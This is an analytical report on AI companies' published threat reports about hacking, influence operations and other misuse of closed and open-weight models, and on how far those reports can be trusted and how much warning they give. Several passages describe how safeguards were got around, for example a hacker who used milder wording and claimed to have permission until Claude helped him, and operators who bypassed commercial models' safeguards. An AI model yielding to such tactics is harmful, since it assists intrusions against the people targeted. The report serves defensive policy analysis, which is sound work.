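Agents can also attract attention during an attack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google found such tools to be fast but to leave conspicuous traces. The hackers in that case used a system called exploit_agent. As recently as September, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target.

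The agents' instruction files are less dependable as evidence than noise on a victim's network, because investigators found Recon and the DeepSeek agent only after someone left a server open. More careful hackers could avoid this mistake by isolating their agents from the rest of their files.

### Whether ordinary hackers still need closed models

Uren (2026) makes the strongest argument that closed developers' reports are losing their value. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in Lawfare in June 2026, argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models. It appeared after the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. If Uren is right, hackers can switch to open-weight models whenever monitoring gets in their way, and closed providers will see less and less of what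 they do.

The main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS, a security research group, learned about him from his working folder on a hacked computer he was using for attacks. He had also edited his CV on that computer, which gave the researchers his full name and location. His prompts were often vague, and Claude did much of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing attack code and collecting data.

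The safeguards on the closed models barely slowed him down. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He then used milder language, repeated that he had permission to test the systems, and got the help he wanted. Uren argues that by June the hacker could have automated just as much with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own computer.

Uren doesn't mention any test in which Qwen repeated these attacks. He cites an evaluation of another open-weight model, Kimi 2.5, which came out about two months after Opus 4.5. Kimi did well on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren also accepts that hackers can't yet have an open-weight model run a whole campaign by itself, and writes that these models speed up the work of "expert users". The man in Addis Ababa was not an expert and needed a model that could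 make up for his lack of skill, so he might have noticed the difference between Claude and Qwen more than a professional would.

The DeepSeek campaign gives Uren some support. An open-weight model chose its own targets, found attack programs and changed its plan when one failed. But the confirmed break-ins came from the hacker's manual work, and Unit 42 noticed that the hacker had given Codex access to folders connected with the successful attacks. Unit 42 had no chat logs to show whether Codex had helped. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek for its weak safeguards, which would mean that the model's ability was not the reason.

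Many other hackers were still using closed models in 2026, including the Russian spies and the ShinyHunters affiliates whom Anthropic caught. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes a Chinese group that used Gemini at every stage of its attacks and an Iranian group that used Gemini and other AI tools to find email addresses and translate messages. Open-weight models could already do some of this work, particularly the translation. These groups may have chosen Gemini because it was convenient, or because they didn't care much whether Google noticed.

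Some criminals may use a closed model without knowing it. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox, a criminal AI service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. A customer who bought Xanthorox to avoid the big AI companies could still have left a record with one of them.

Underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to a Google finding cited in The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. The increase may mean that free models don't meet all of hackers' needs. But prices can also rise because providers close accounts faster, and some buyers may want cheap computing power for purposes other than hacking. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found that thieves had left victims with fraudulent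 cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026).

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes an attacker who claimed during ransom negotiations to have used frontier AI models and specialised agent software to break into a company. Unit 42 found that the attack used more than 50 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue and achieved what would normally take several human teams about two weeks. The claim about frontier models is less reliable than these findings because the attacker wanted to frighten the victim into paying.

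These cases show which models hackers choose, while Uren's argument is about which ones they need. A hacker who could manage with Qwen may still prefer Claude because it makes fewer mistakes and doesn't require an expensive computer. As long as enough hackers make that choice, providers will keep learning about ordinary hacking as well as the most advanced kind.

But providers will probably lose sight of the most cautious hackers first, such as UNC6508, which seems to have run its own models inside victims' systems. Many hackers may also use both commercial and open-weight models, as the Chinese police unit that OpenAI investigated seems to have done. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google found attackers using both to look for software flaws, develop attacks and write malware. A provider might then see only the work that a hacker couldn't do well enough with an open-weight model.

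## What providers miss and how far their reports can be trusted

Providers also miss some of the misuse of their own closed models. They choose which detected cases to publish, and usually nobody outside the company has read the conversations. Threat reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but poor evidence of how common it is or whether it is growing.

### What escapes a provider's logs

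Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no record of their conversations. The platform that offered Claude to virologists used such a service, so Anthropic could not read most of what the scientists asked. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners that retained nothing.

When someone uses a stolen API key or goes through a reseller, the provider may have the conversations but connect them to the wrong person. After one break-in, hackers linked to ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Their activity seemed to come from the key's owner.

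Resellers also make it hard to count users. The reseller's account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers, while the person who produced fake news in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts. The number of banned accounts can therefore be far lower or far higher than the number of people behind them. Some people who think they are using Claude don't appear in Anthropic's logs at all. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold cheap access to "Claude" and secretly sent customers' requests to a different model.

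Providers can also fail to recognise misuse even when they can see the whole conversation. An Iranian threat actor used Claude to build spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the actor asked for small web-development jobs. The refusal rate therefore covers only the requests that were easiest to recognise. In one of three linked Chinese surveillance operations, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

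When an operation uses several companies' models, each company may see only a harmless part. The Chinese dating-app studio used Claude for conversations, an image-editing model for profile pictures, and a small model to suggest replies and score how attractive faces were. Anthropic had a better chance of understanding the business because the studio also used Claude to build the apps. The other providers would probably have seen only pictures and short replies.

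Finally, a provider may see someone build a system but never see it used. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to write Lakana 360, a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can write a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant's account but acknowledges that this had no effect on the finished system. The system runs on local machines with a local language model, so Anthropic won't see whom the intelligence service investigates.

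### Why bans don't show a trend

Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". In most of the report's hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself. But in Anthropic's study of banned hackers, the people behind most of the 832 accounts had used Claude only for preparation.

Counting every ban would avoid this problem but still wouldn't show whether misuse was rising. Suppose a provider bans 200 accounts for fraud in each of two years. The table shows two ways this could happen.

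| | Fraudulent accounts, year 1 | Share caught | Fraudulent accounts, year 2 | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud doubles | 1,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 10% |
| Fraud halves | 1,000 | 20% | 500 | 40% |

Both rows give 200 bans a year. Fraudsters might have become better at hiding, as in the first row, or the provider might have introduced a better classifier, as in the second. Better detection can also make misuse seem to rise when it hasn't, as may have happened in the 832-account study.

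The provider knows how many accounts it banned, but not how many it missed. It could estimate the share it catches by having staff run test accounts that imitate known kinds of fraud and counting how many its systems find. This would make the trend easier to judge but would not cover kinds of fraud that nobody had thought to imitate.

### Results that only the operators reported

Much of what a provider knows about an operation's success comes from the operators, who may be boasting to a boss or a customer. Anthropic linked an Istanbul technology company to a platform with about 1,000 fake X accounts for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The company's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one senior Malaysian official. Anthropic could not verify the figures, which came from software the company was selling. Even accurate figures would not show that any voter had seen the posts,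 because they counted engagement produced by fake accounts.

Users' later behavior can be better evidence than their claims. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours, its members asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. People who want help with a failure have little reason to invent one, so Anthropic's conclusion that the test failed is fairly convincing.

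OpenAI is often careful to distinguish what users wrote with ChatGPT from what they did with it. Its February 2026 report describes users, probably in China, who wrote emails offering paid consulting work to American officials and policy analysts. OpenAI suspected the users were trying to recruit these people as intelligence sources, but it couldn't tell whether the users had sent the emails or whether anyone had replied. News coverage that describes such a case as a completed operation goes beyond the evidence.

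### Commercial motives and OpenAI's June 2026 report

Providers also have commercial reasons to publish some findings and not others. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, so they benefit when open-weight models or foreign rivals look dangerous. The companies they accuse of distillation are direct competitors. Some security researchers dismissed Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 as marketing.

OpenAI had an even more direct interest in the subject of its June 2026 report, because it relies on AI data centres. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably from China. The accounts in the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign wrote posts in which supposed Americans complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. OpenAI thought the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company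 with provincial government clients.

The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to a network of X accounts whose supposed owners complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. The connection is indirect, because OpenAI's models do not seem to have written any of these complaints. OpenAI based it on how the accounts reposted the campaign's material, and on one occasion when accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The accounts were new and had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended them independently.

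This makes it likely that the same people were behind both groups, but does not prove it. OpenAI called the complaints about ChatGPT data "entirely false". Readers mostly have to take its word for that, since the accused company also had the best information about its own security.

Hardly anyone noticed either campaign. OpenAI gave "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale and found no meaningful spread for "Data Center Bandwagon". OpenAI still considered the campaigns important because they showed which arguments Chinese operators were testing against American AI infrastructure, and it compared them with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare-earth companies. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) also saw a resemblance, noting that Chinese accounts had posed as Texans in 2022 to oppose rare-earth processing plants.

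The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing of OpenAI's findings "convenient", because the company was pushing hard for more data centres and benefited from presenting those who opposed them as partly foreign-driven. TechSpot objected that OpenAI described the accounts as "claiming" that electricity was getting more expensive, when Bloomberg had found price rises of up to 267% near data centres.

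Independent researchers had found little sign of a larger Chinese campaign. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence operations, told NPR, "We haven't found much," in WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. He thought the people talking about data centres were real people with real opinions. Experts quoted in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* thought that any foreign interference was probably just adding to existing tensions.

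OpenAI's Ben Nimmo agreed with much of this. He told reporters that the operation had tried to interfere in an existing debate and showed no signs of success. But a company can't control how others use its findings. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected Republicans and supporters of AI to use the report to back up claims of foreign meddling.

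Some investors were already making much stronger claims. Kevin O'Leary, backing a huge data centre in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. OpenAI's report does not support the accusation, because it covers fake accounts, not payments to American activists.

OpenAI's interests probably affected its choice of subject more than its findings. It devoted a whole report to two campaigns that almost nobody had noticed, but it stated plainly that they had failed. Anthropic also reports unflattering details, such as the surveillance work that its safeguards did not stop. Readers should be most cautious about a provider's conclusions from a case, especially those that support a policy the company wants.

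### What outsiders have confirmed

Outsiders sometimes find the same operation without the provider's logs. The research group INPACT, through its All Eyes on Wagner project, tipped off Anthropic about the Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic. Its reporting independently confirmed who was involved and traced the radio station's creation and funding to the Wagner Group in 2017.

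This strongly supports Anthropic's account, but it also shows a weakness in Anthropic's detection, because the company needed a tip to find the influence operation it rated highest for reach. OpenAI also needed help to find the Russian user behind the articles by the fictitious Dr Manuel Godsin. It began investigating after a lead from Meta, which banned the operation's Facebook pages.

Microsoft (2026) supports much of what Anthropic wrote about the hotel Wi-Fi attacks by GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group. Microsoft linked the attackers to Midnight Blizzard based on their techniques and choice of victims. The malware also looks similar in both accounts. Anthropic lists a program named CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft describes one that posed as a "Cloud Sync Service". Both companies also found malware that stopped a computer's security software from updating.

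The security company ReliaQuest described the hotel attacks eight days before Microsoft did. *Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials* (Paganini, 2026) reports that ReliaQuest found compromised Wi-Fi at conference centres as well as hotels.

Microsoft's account is not a fully independent check, because Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating on the investigation. Microsoft observed that the hackers used AI for a significant part of their operations and changed their malware rapidly. This fits Anthropic's description of AI agents that rebuilt the malware, but the evidence that Claude did this work comes from Anthropic.

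Social media posts can confirm that an operation published what its operators wrote with AI. Anthropic found a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that exactly matched text from Claude, and it linked to an archived copy of the post. Readers can check that the post exists, but they can't verify the match because only Anthropic can see the text in its logs. Anthropic also couldn't tell how much of the Russian outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

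Public warnings can confirm that a scam reached real people. OpenAI described scammers, probably in Cambodia, who posed as American law firms and offered to recover money lost to earlier scams. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued alerts about the same scam. The scammers' messages suggested that some victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

These checks cover individual cases, mostly ones that left public traces. An independent auditor would go further by comparing a report with the logs behind it and examining a random sample of bans the company had decided not to publish. No independent audit of a threat report seems to have been published.

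*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside assessments of AI companies' safety and security practices, found in January that third parties' access to the most advanced systems still depended on the developers' discretion. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that information about content moderation can come only from developers and tends to be "sparsely reported". Nobody outside the companies can judge how selective their reports are until auditors can see the cases they leave out.

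### The cost to ordinary users

An audit would also let more people see private conversations. Monitoring already intrudes on privacy, because a provider looking for a few criminals has to scan the requests of many people who have done nothing wrong. Software does most of the scanning, but staff read some of the conversations.

Some of the people whose information reaches a provider never chose to use its model. Users of the Chinese dating apps wrote about serious illness or acute distress to matches they thought were human, and Anthropic found these messages when it sampled the conversations. Xiaomi ran its customers' sessions through Claude as part of its distillation campaign, which exposed to Anthropic the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people. OpenAI obtained one of the Cambodian dating scam's status reports, which identified individual victims, and removed their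 details before publishing an excerpt.

Zero data retention protects customers from some of this, but it also protects people who misuse the model. If Anthropic insists on storing the data of anyone who uses its models' advanced biological abilities, a legitimate scientist with confidential results may prefer an open-weight model.

In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and shows staff a description of each remaining group. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, even though no single conversation had broken the rules.

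Clio could also help show whether misuse is growing. If Anthropic applied the same categories to a random sample of conversations every month, it could publish the share that involved malware, for example, without identifying anyone. This would be more informative than a count of bans, but it would still miss conversations Anthropic had not kept and misuse Claude did not recognise.

Clio is less useful for finding one unusual person. The rule against showing small groups protects privacy, but it could hide someone like the consultant in Mali, whose project probably resembled few others. Once Anthropic suspects a user, its investigators still have to read that user's conversations to find out what the person is doing.

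## How much warning the reports gave, and what stays useful under open weights

Threat reports help people prepare for the misuse of open-weight models only if the reports come out early enough. Warning time measures how early a report is, from the date other people can act on it to the date an open-weight model can support the same misuse. It is negative if the open-weight model came first.

Warning time equals the open-weight lag minus the closed model's age when the report comes out. If open models take six months to match a closed model, and a report on its misuse appears when the model is four months old, defenders get two months of warning. In those four months, criminals start using the model, the provider notices them, and investigators finish and publish their work.

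### The warning from GTG-1002

Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and reported it publicly on 13 November. Anthropic named Claude Code as the tool the group used, but not the model behind it. The best Claude model on sale at the time was Opus 4.1, released on 5 August. When the report appeared, 100 days of the lag between Opus 4.1's release and open-weight models catching up had already passed.

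AISI's published pairings of open and closed models include Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, but not Opus 4.1. An open-weight model that matches Opus 4.5 at hacking should be at least as good as any model GTG-1002 used, so these pairings give the latest likely date for open-weight models to catch up with what the group had.

| Comparison | Open-weight model | Warning after 13 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
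| Opus 4.1 on Epoch AI's index of general ability | Qwen3-235B-A22B, July 2025 | None (111 days late) |
| Opus 4.5 on AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | At most about five months |
| Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | At most about seven months |

The first row is the least relevant, because a general index is a poor guide to whether a model can keep a break-in going for hours. Epoch AI scored Alibaba's Qwen model at 145.8 and Opus 4.1 at 144.7, a difference well within the margin of error.

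AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged six to ten months behind closed models at hacking. If the same lag applied to Opus 4.1, an open model would have matched it between February and June 2026, so the best estimate is probably that defenders had about three to seven months of warning. If the group used the older Opus 4, from May 2025, the warning could have been as short as nine days.

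Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities during the ten days after it detected the campaign, which gave them about seven weeks more warning than the public. The November report was less useful to security teams without a sharing agreement than these dates suggest, because it contained no indicators of compromise.

### The warning from the September 2026 report

Anthropic published its next major threat report on 10 September 2026, almost ten months later. The oldest cases in it date from December 2025, so some were about nine months old at publication. That delay alone is longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models currently lag.

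Anthropic says the hacking cases involved misuse of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but doesn't say which versions. The table shows how much warning the report gave for three versions that the hackers could have used.

| Closed model | Release date | Age when the report came out | If the lag is four months | If the lag is seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 9.6 months | 5.6 months late | 2.6 months late |
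| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 7.2 months | 3.2 months late | 0.2 months late |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 4.8 months | 0.8 months late | 2.2 months early |

AISI's tests support the first row, because GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on the simulated attack about three months before the report came out. The report may have given some warning about newer models, such as Opus 5, which one reseller's customer used to write the orthopoxvirus application. But nobody has measured the lag in biology well enough to calculate when open-weight models will catch up.

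Public reports have given defenders less warning since the first disclosures. Defenders had five to ten months after February 2024 before an open model matched GPT-4, and perhaps three to seven months after the report on GTG-1002. For most of the hacking in the September report, open models had already caught up by the time it was published. Anthropic published its account of Z.ai's search for hacking skills 13 days after the weights of GLM-5.3 were released.

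Private sharing may have been much faster. Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but it gives few dates. A partner that heard about a December case by the end of that month would have had roughly three to six months before an open model matched Opus 4.5. The public also learned about one method early, when Microsoft described the attacks on hotel Wi-Fi in July.

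Anthropic could shorten the delay by publishing cases every three months, once it has finished investigating them. Publishing too early can alert suspects or spread mistakes. Anthropic did publish some findings between the two reports, including the study of 832 banned accounts in June.

### Why the misuse was on older models

Anthropic reported in September that it had found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one distillation campaign. It credits safeguards that greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful hacking tasks. Z.ai's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills supports this explanation.

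There are other likely reasons. Anthropic gives Mythos only to approved organisations. Older and smaller models are cheaper, and a hacker whose scaffolding already works with one has little reason to switch. Anthropic also needs time to find and investigate misuse, so any report will contain fewer cases involving the newest models. And some people may have misused Fable without Anthropic noticing.

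Threat reports mostly describe abilities that open models already have or will soon have, so they are poor forecasts of the most dangerous things a future open-weight model could do. Tests of the best closed models forecast those better. In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, and governments issued international warnings. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI found it level with Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model. Anyone who acted on the April results had six or seven months to prepare, even though nobody had reported criminal use of Mythos.

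Threat reports show what people will choose to do with a model, which tests don't. Guru and colleagues present their study of banned accounts partly as a guide to how hackers will misuse stronger models. Hackers who have practised on Claude will have working scaffolding when a good enough open model comes out, so they may need very little time to switch.

### What carries over to open models

A late report can still be useful, because much of what a provider learns about attackers doesn't depend on the model they used.

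| What the provider learns or builds | When attackers move to open-weight models | Who can still use it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' aims | Carries over | Likely targets, governments |
| Techniques | Mostly carry over | Security teams, software companies, online platforms |
| Indicators of compromise | Go out of date quickly | Security teams, mainly to find past break-ins |
| Measured uplift | Applies to open models of similar ability | Open-weight developers, testers |
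| Classifiers | Don't work on private copies | Hosting companies, closed providers |
| Refusals and bans | Mostly stop working | Hosting companies, closed providers |

Attackers' aims change slowly. The Russian group GTG-20006 repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials and companies in the drone supply chain. A drone company that learns this should expect the group to return, whichever model the attackers use next. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi also kept nearly all its original aims after ChatGPT refused to help.

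Information about many attack techniques also stays useful. GTG-20006 mainly got into accounts through device code phishing, which abuses a sign-in method meant for devices such as televisions. The attacker starts a login, receives a short code, and persuades the victim to enter it on the real sign-in page, which gives the attacker access to the victim's account. An organisation that doesn't need this sign-in method can turn it off, and the attack will then fail even if a better model writes the phishing email.

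The same group took over WhatsApp accounts by linking them to browsers it controlled. It turned off read receipts so that victims wouldn't notice, then copied their conversations in bulk. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Users can protect themselves by checking their list of linked devices.

A list of techniques seen on a closed model will have gaps, though, because the model refuses some requests. Providers see people attempt the refused techniques but rarely see how they would work in practice. For example, if Claude had named the people whom the operator in the Central African Republic wanted to accuse, the operator's next steps could have been quite different.

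Indicators of compromise lose their value fastest, especially when AI agents keep rebuilding the malware, as GTG-20006's agents did. But old indicators can help a security team search its past records. The Chinese-linked group UNC6508 stayed inside some research networks for more than a year, so even a nine-month-old address could reveal an intruder who is still there.

An estimate of uplift applies to one generation of models. An open-weight model as capable as the one GTG-1002 used could probably provide similar help with the same scaffolding. It might provide more, because the operators wouldn't have to disguise their requests, or less, if its good test scores came mainly from short tasks. Either way, the estimate will be too low once better open models come out.

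### Safeguards that stay with the provider

Guru and colleagues used their findings to improve Anthropic's classifiers and probes. A probe is a small detector that reads a model's internal activity as the model runs. Anthropic also blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as those for help with ransomware, in real time on its most capable models. It has a separate programme for verified security professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

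None of this protects a downloaded copy of another company's model. A probe made for Claude wouldn't work on Qwen without retraining, because the two models represent information differently.

A classifier that reads only text is easier to reuse. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral claims it performs as well as models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. A hosting company could turn the findings of a threat report into rules for such a classifier. But a hacker who runs a model privately can leave the classifier out.

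Refusals can make a large difference while the developer controls the model. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test, while GLM-5.2 refused none. A ban also gives the provider a record of the user, which could help if the user later returns to a closed model.

### Who can use the findings

Online platforms can use findings about how criminals make money. One hacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies the hacker had also broken into and extorted. The hacker seemed to search published flaw reports for ways to attack particular targets. Companies that pay such rewards could look for people who report a flaw around the time of a data theft.

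Banks can act on stolen financial data without knowing anything about the model. Another ShinyHunters affiliate ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the victims' addresses. The affiliate also had data on about 400,000 customers of a telecoms company, including bank account numbers. A bank that received these records could cancel the cards and watch the accounts for fraud.

Defenders can also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke into them in July 2026. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thought this was overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

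Papadatos's point also applies to warnings. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw known to be exploited. A three-month warning is about twice that long, but it is probably too short for a hospital to replace old equipment.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Open-weight developers can use knowledge about misuse before they release a model, while they can still change it or keep it private. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights in August 2025.

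*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web during training. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

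The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with other open-weight models and found that gpt-oss might slightly, but not substantially, increase what open models could do in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

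This is a much better test than asking an unaltered model harmful questions and counting its refusals, because attackers can remove the refusals. But it covers only biology and hacking. OpenAI's threat reports had also described many scams and influence operations, and a developer could use those cases to design more tests.

The comparison with existing open models can also miss a large increase in danger over several releases, if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one. The results may become outdated too, because better scaffolding can make an old model more useful to attackers. OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if that happens.

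Other developers are less open about their preparations. Z.ai, for example, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks from the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information it covers:

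- weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get around their safeguards
- threats to models, including possible attackers and indicators of compromise
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking

Members may use the information only for safety and security, such as detecting threats or testing their models. The agreement is deliberately narrow. A provider could share a new way of tricking models into helping hackers, but an ordinary romance scam or fake news site would probably fall outside it.

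The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety methods. They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking questions that people could ask for good or bad purposes. The Forum claims that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but does not describe any. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had found the details of how members used the agreement unclear.

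The Forum's biggest gap is in its membership. Some members have released open-weight models, but Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not belong. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading AI companies, though its members may hesitate to include companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. A collection of working jailbreaks would also be useful for distillation.

Banks, most security firms and some hosting companies, such as Hugging Face, are also outside the Forum. Many of them signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, whose signatories include Hugging Face, Mastercard, Visa, CrowdStrike and Anthropic. Signing shows an interest in working together but does not give a company access to a provider's findings. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre, a body that combines intelligence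 from different organisations.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but neither covers most misuse by users. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident. Three involve stolen or altered model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model that deceives its developer. Misuse by a user would normally count only under the fourth, harm from a "catastrophic risk".

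To meet this very high threshold, the model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control.

None of the cases in Anthropic's or OpenAI's reports clearly meets this definition. GTG-1002 broke into several organisations, but there is no sign of damage on that scale, and people approved the main steps. The five biology cases involved no known weapon or injury. Developers must report to California within 15 days, but for misuse the 15 days start only after a catastrophe, so the report comes too late to serve as a warning.

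New York uses the same definitions. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version also counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as an incident, according to the National Law Review. That might have covered some cases of stolen API keys or banned resellers, but the final version leaves it out. The governor signed the act on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027.

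Even if a case qualified, other defenders might not hear about it for a long time. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. California will begin publishing summaries in 2027, and CalMatters (2025) reports that companies may ask for trade secrets to be removed from what legislators see. New York's annual summaries, which will use anonymized, combined data, begin in 2028. Both states can pass reports to other government bodies sooner, but an annual summary could easily arrive after open-weight models have caught up.

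The laws may also not cover many open-weight developers. They apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly one seventeenth of the threshold, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 used even less. Newer open models may be larger. But if a developer can match last year's best closed models with far less computing power, regulators can't use a computing threshold to identify which models are dangerous.

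The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would benefit from fewer legal duties, argues that companies should share near misses and early warning signs voluntarily because broad legal duties could discourage them from sharing anything. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and treats near-miss reporting and voluntary channels as choices separate from mandatory thresholds. A law could therefore require providers to report the most serious misuse before anyone is hurt, and leave ordinary cases to voluntary sharing.

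### Whether any warning changed a defence in time

There seems to be no published case of an outside organisation clearly changing its defences because of a threat report before an open-weight model could support the same misuse, though some cases come close.

Anthropic improved its classifiers for detecting hacking after it caught GTG-1002, probably before any open model matched Opus 4.1 at carrying out long break-ins. This made Claude harder to misuse but did nothing to protect people from attackers using open models.

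OpenAI's discovery of North Korean malware in February 2025 improved outside defences, because several security products began to detect the files. But the hackers had only wanted help with debugging, and DeepSeek-R1, released the month before, could probably have provided it. The new detection didn't depend on which model the hackers used next, because OpenAI had found the malware files themselves.

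Some warnings may have succeeded without anyone writing about them. Security teams rarely explain publicly why they added a detection rule, and Anthropic's private partners may have acted months before its reports came out. Providers could make this easier to check by publishing, for each case, the model version involved and the date they first told anyone outside the company.
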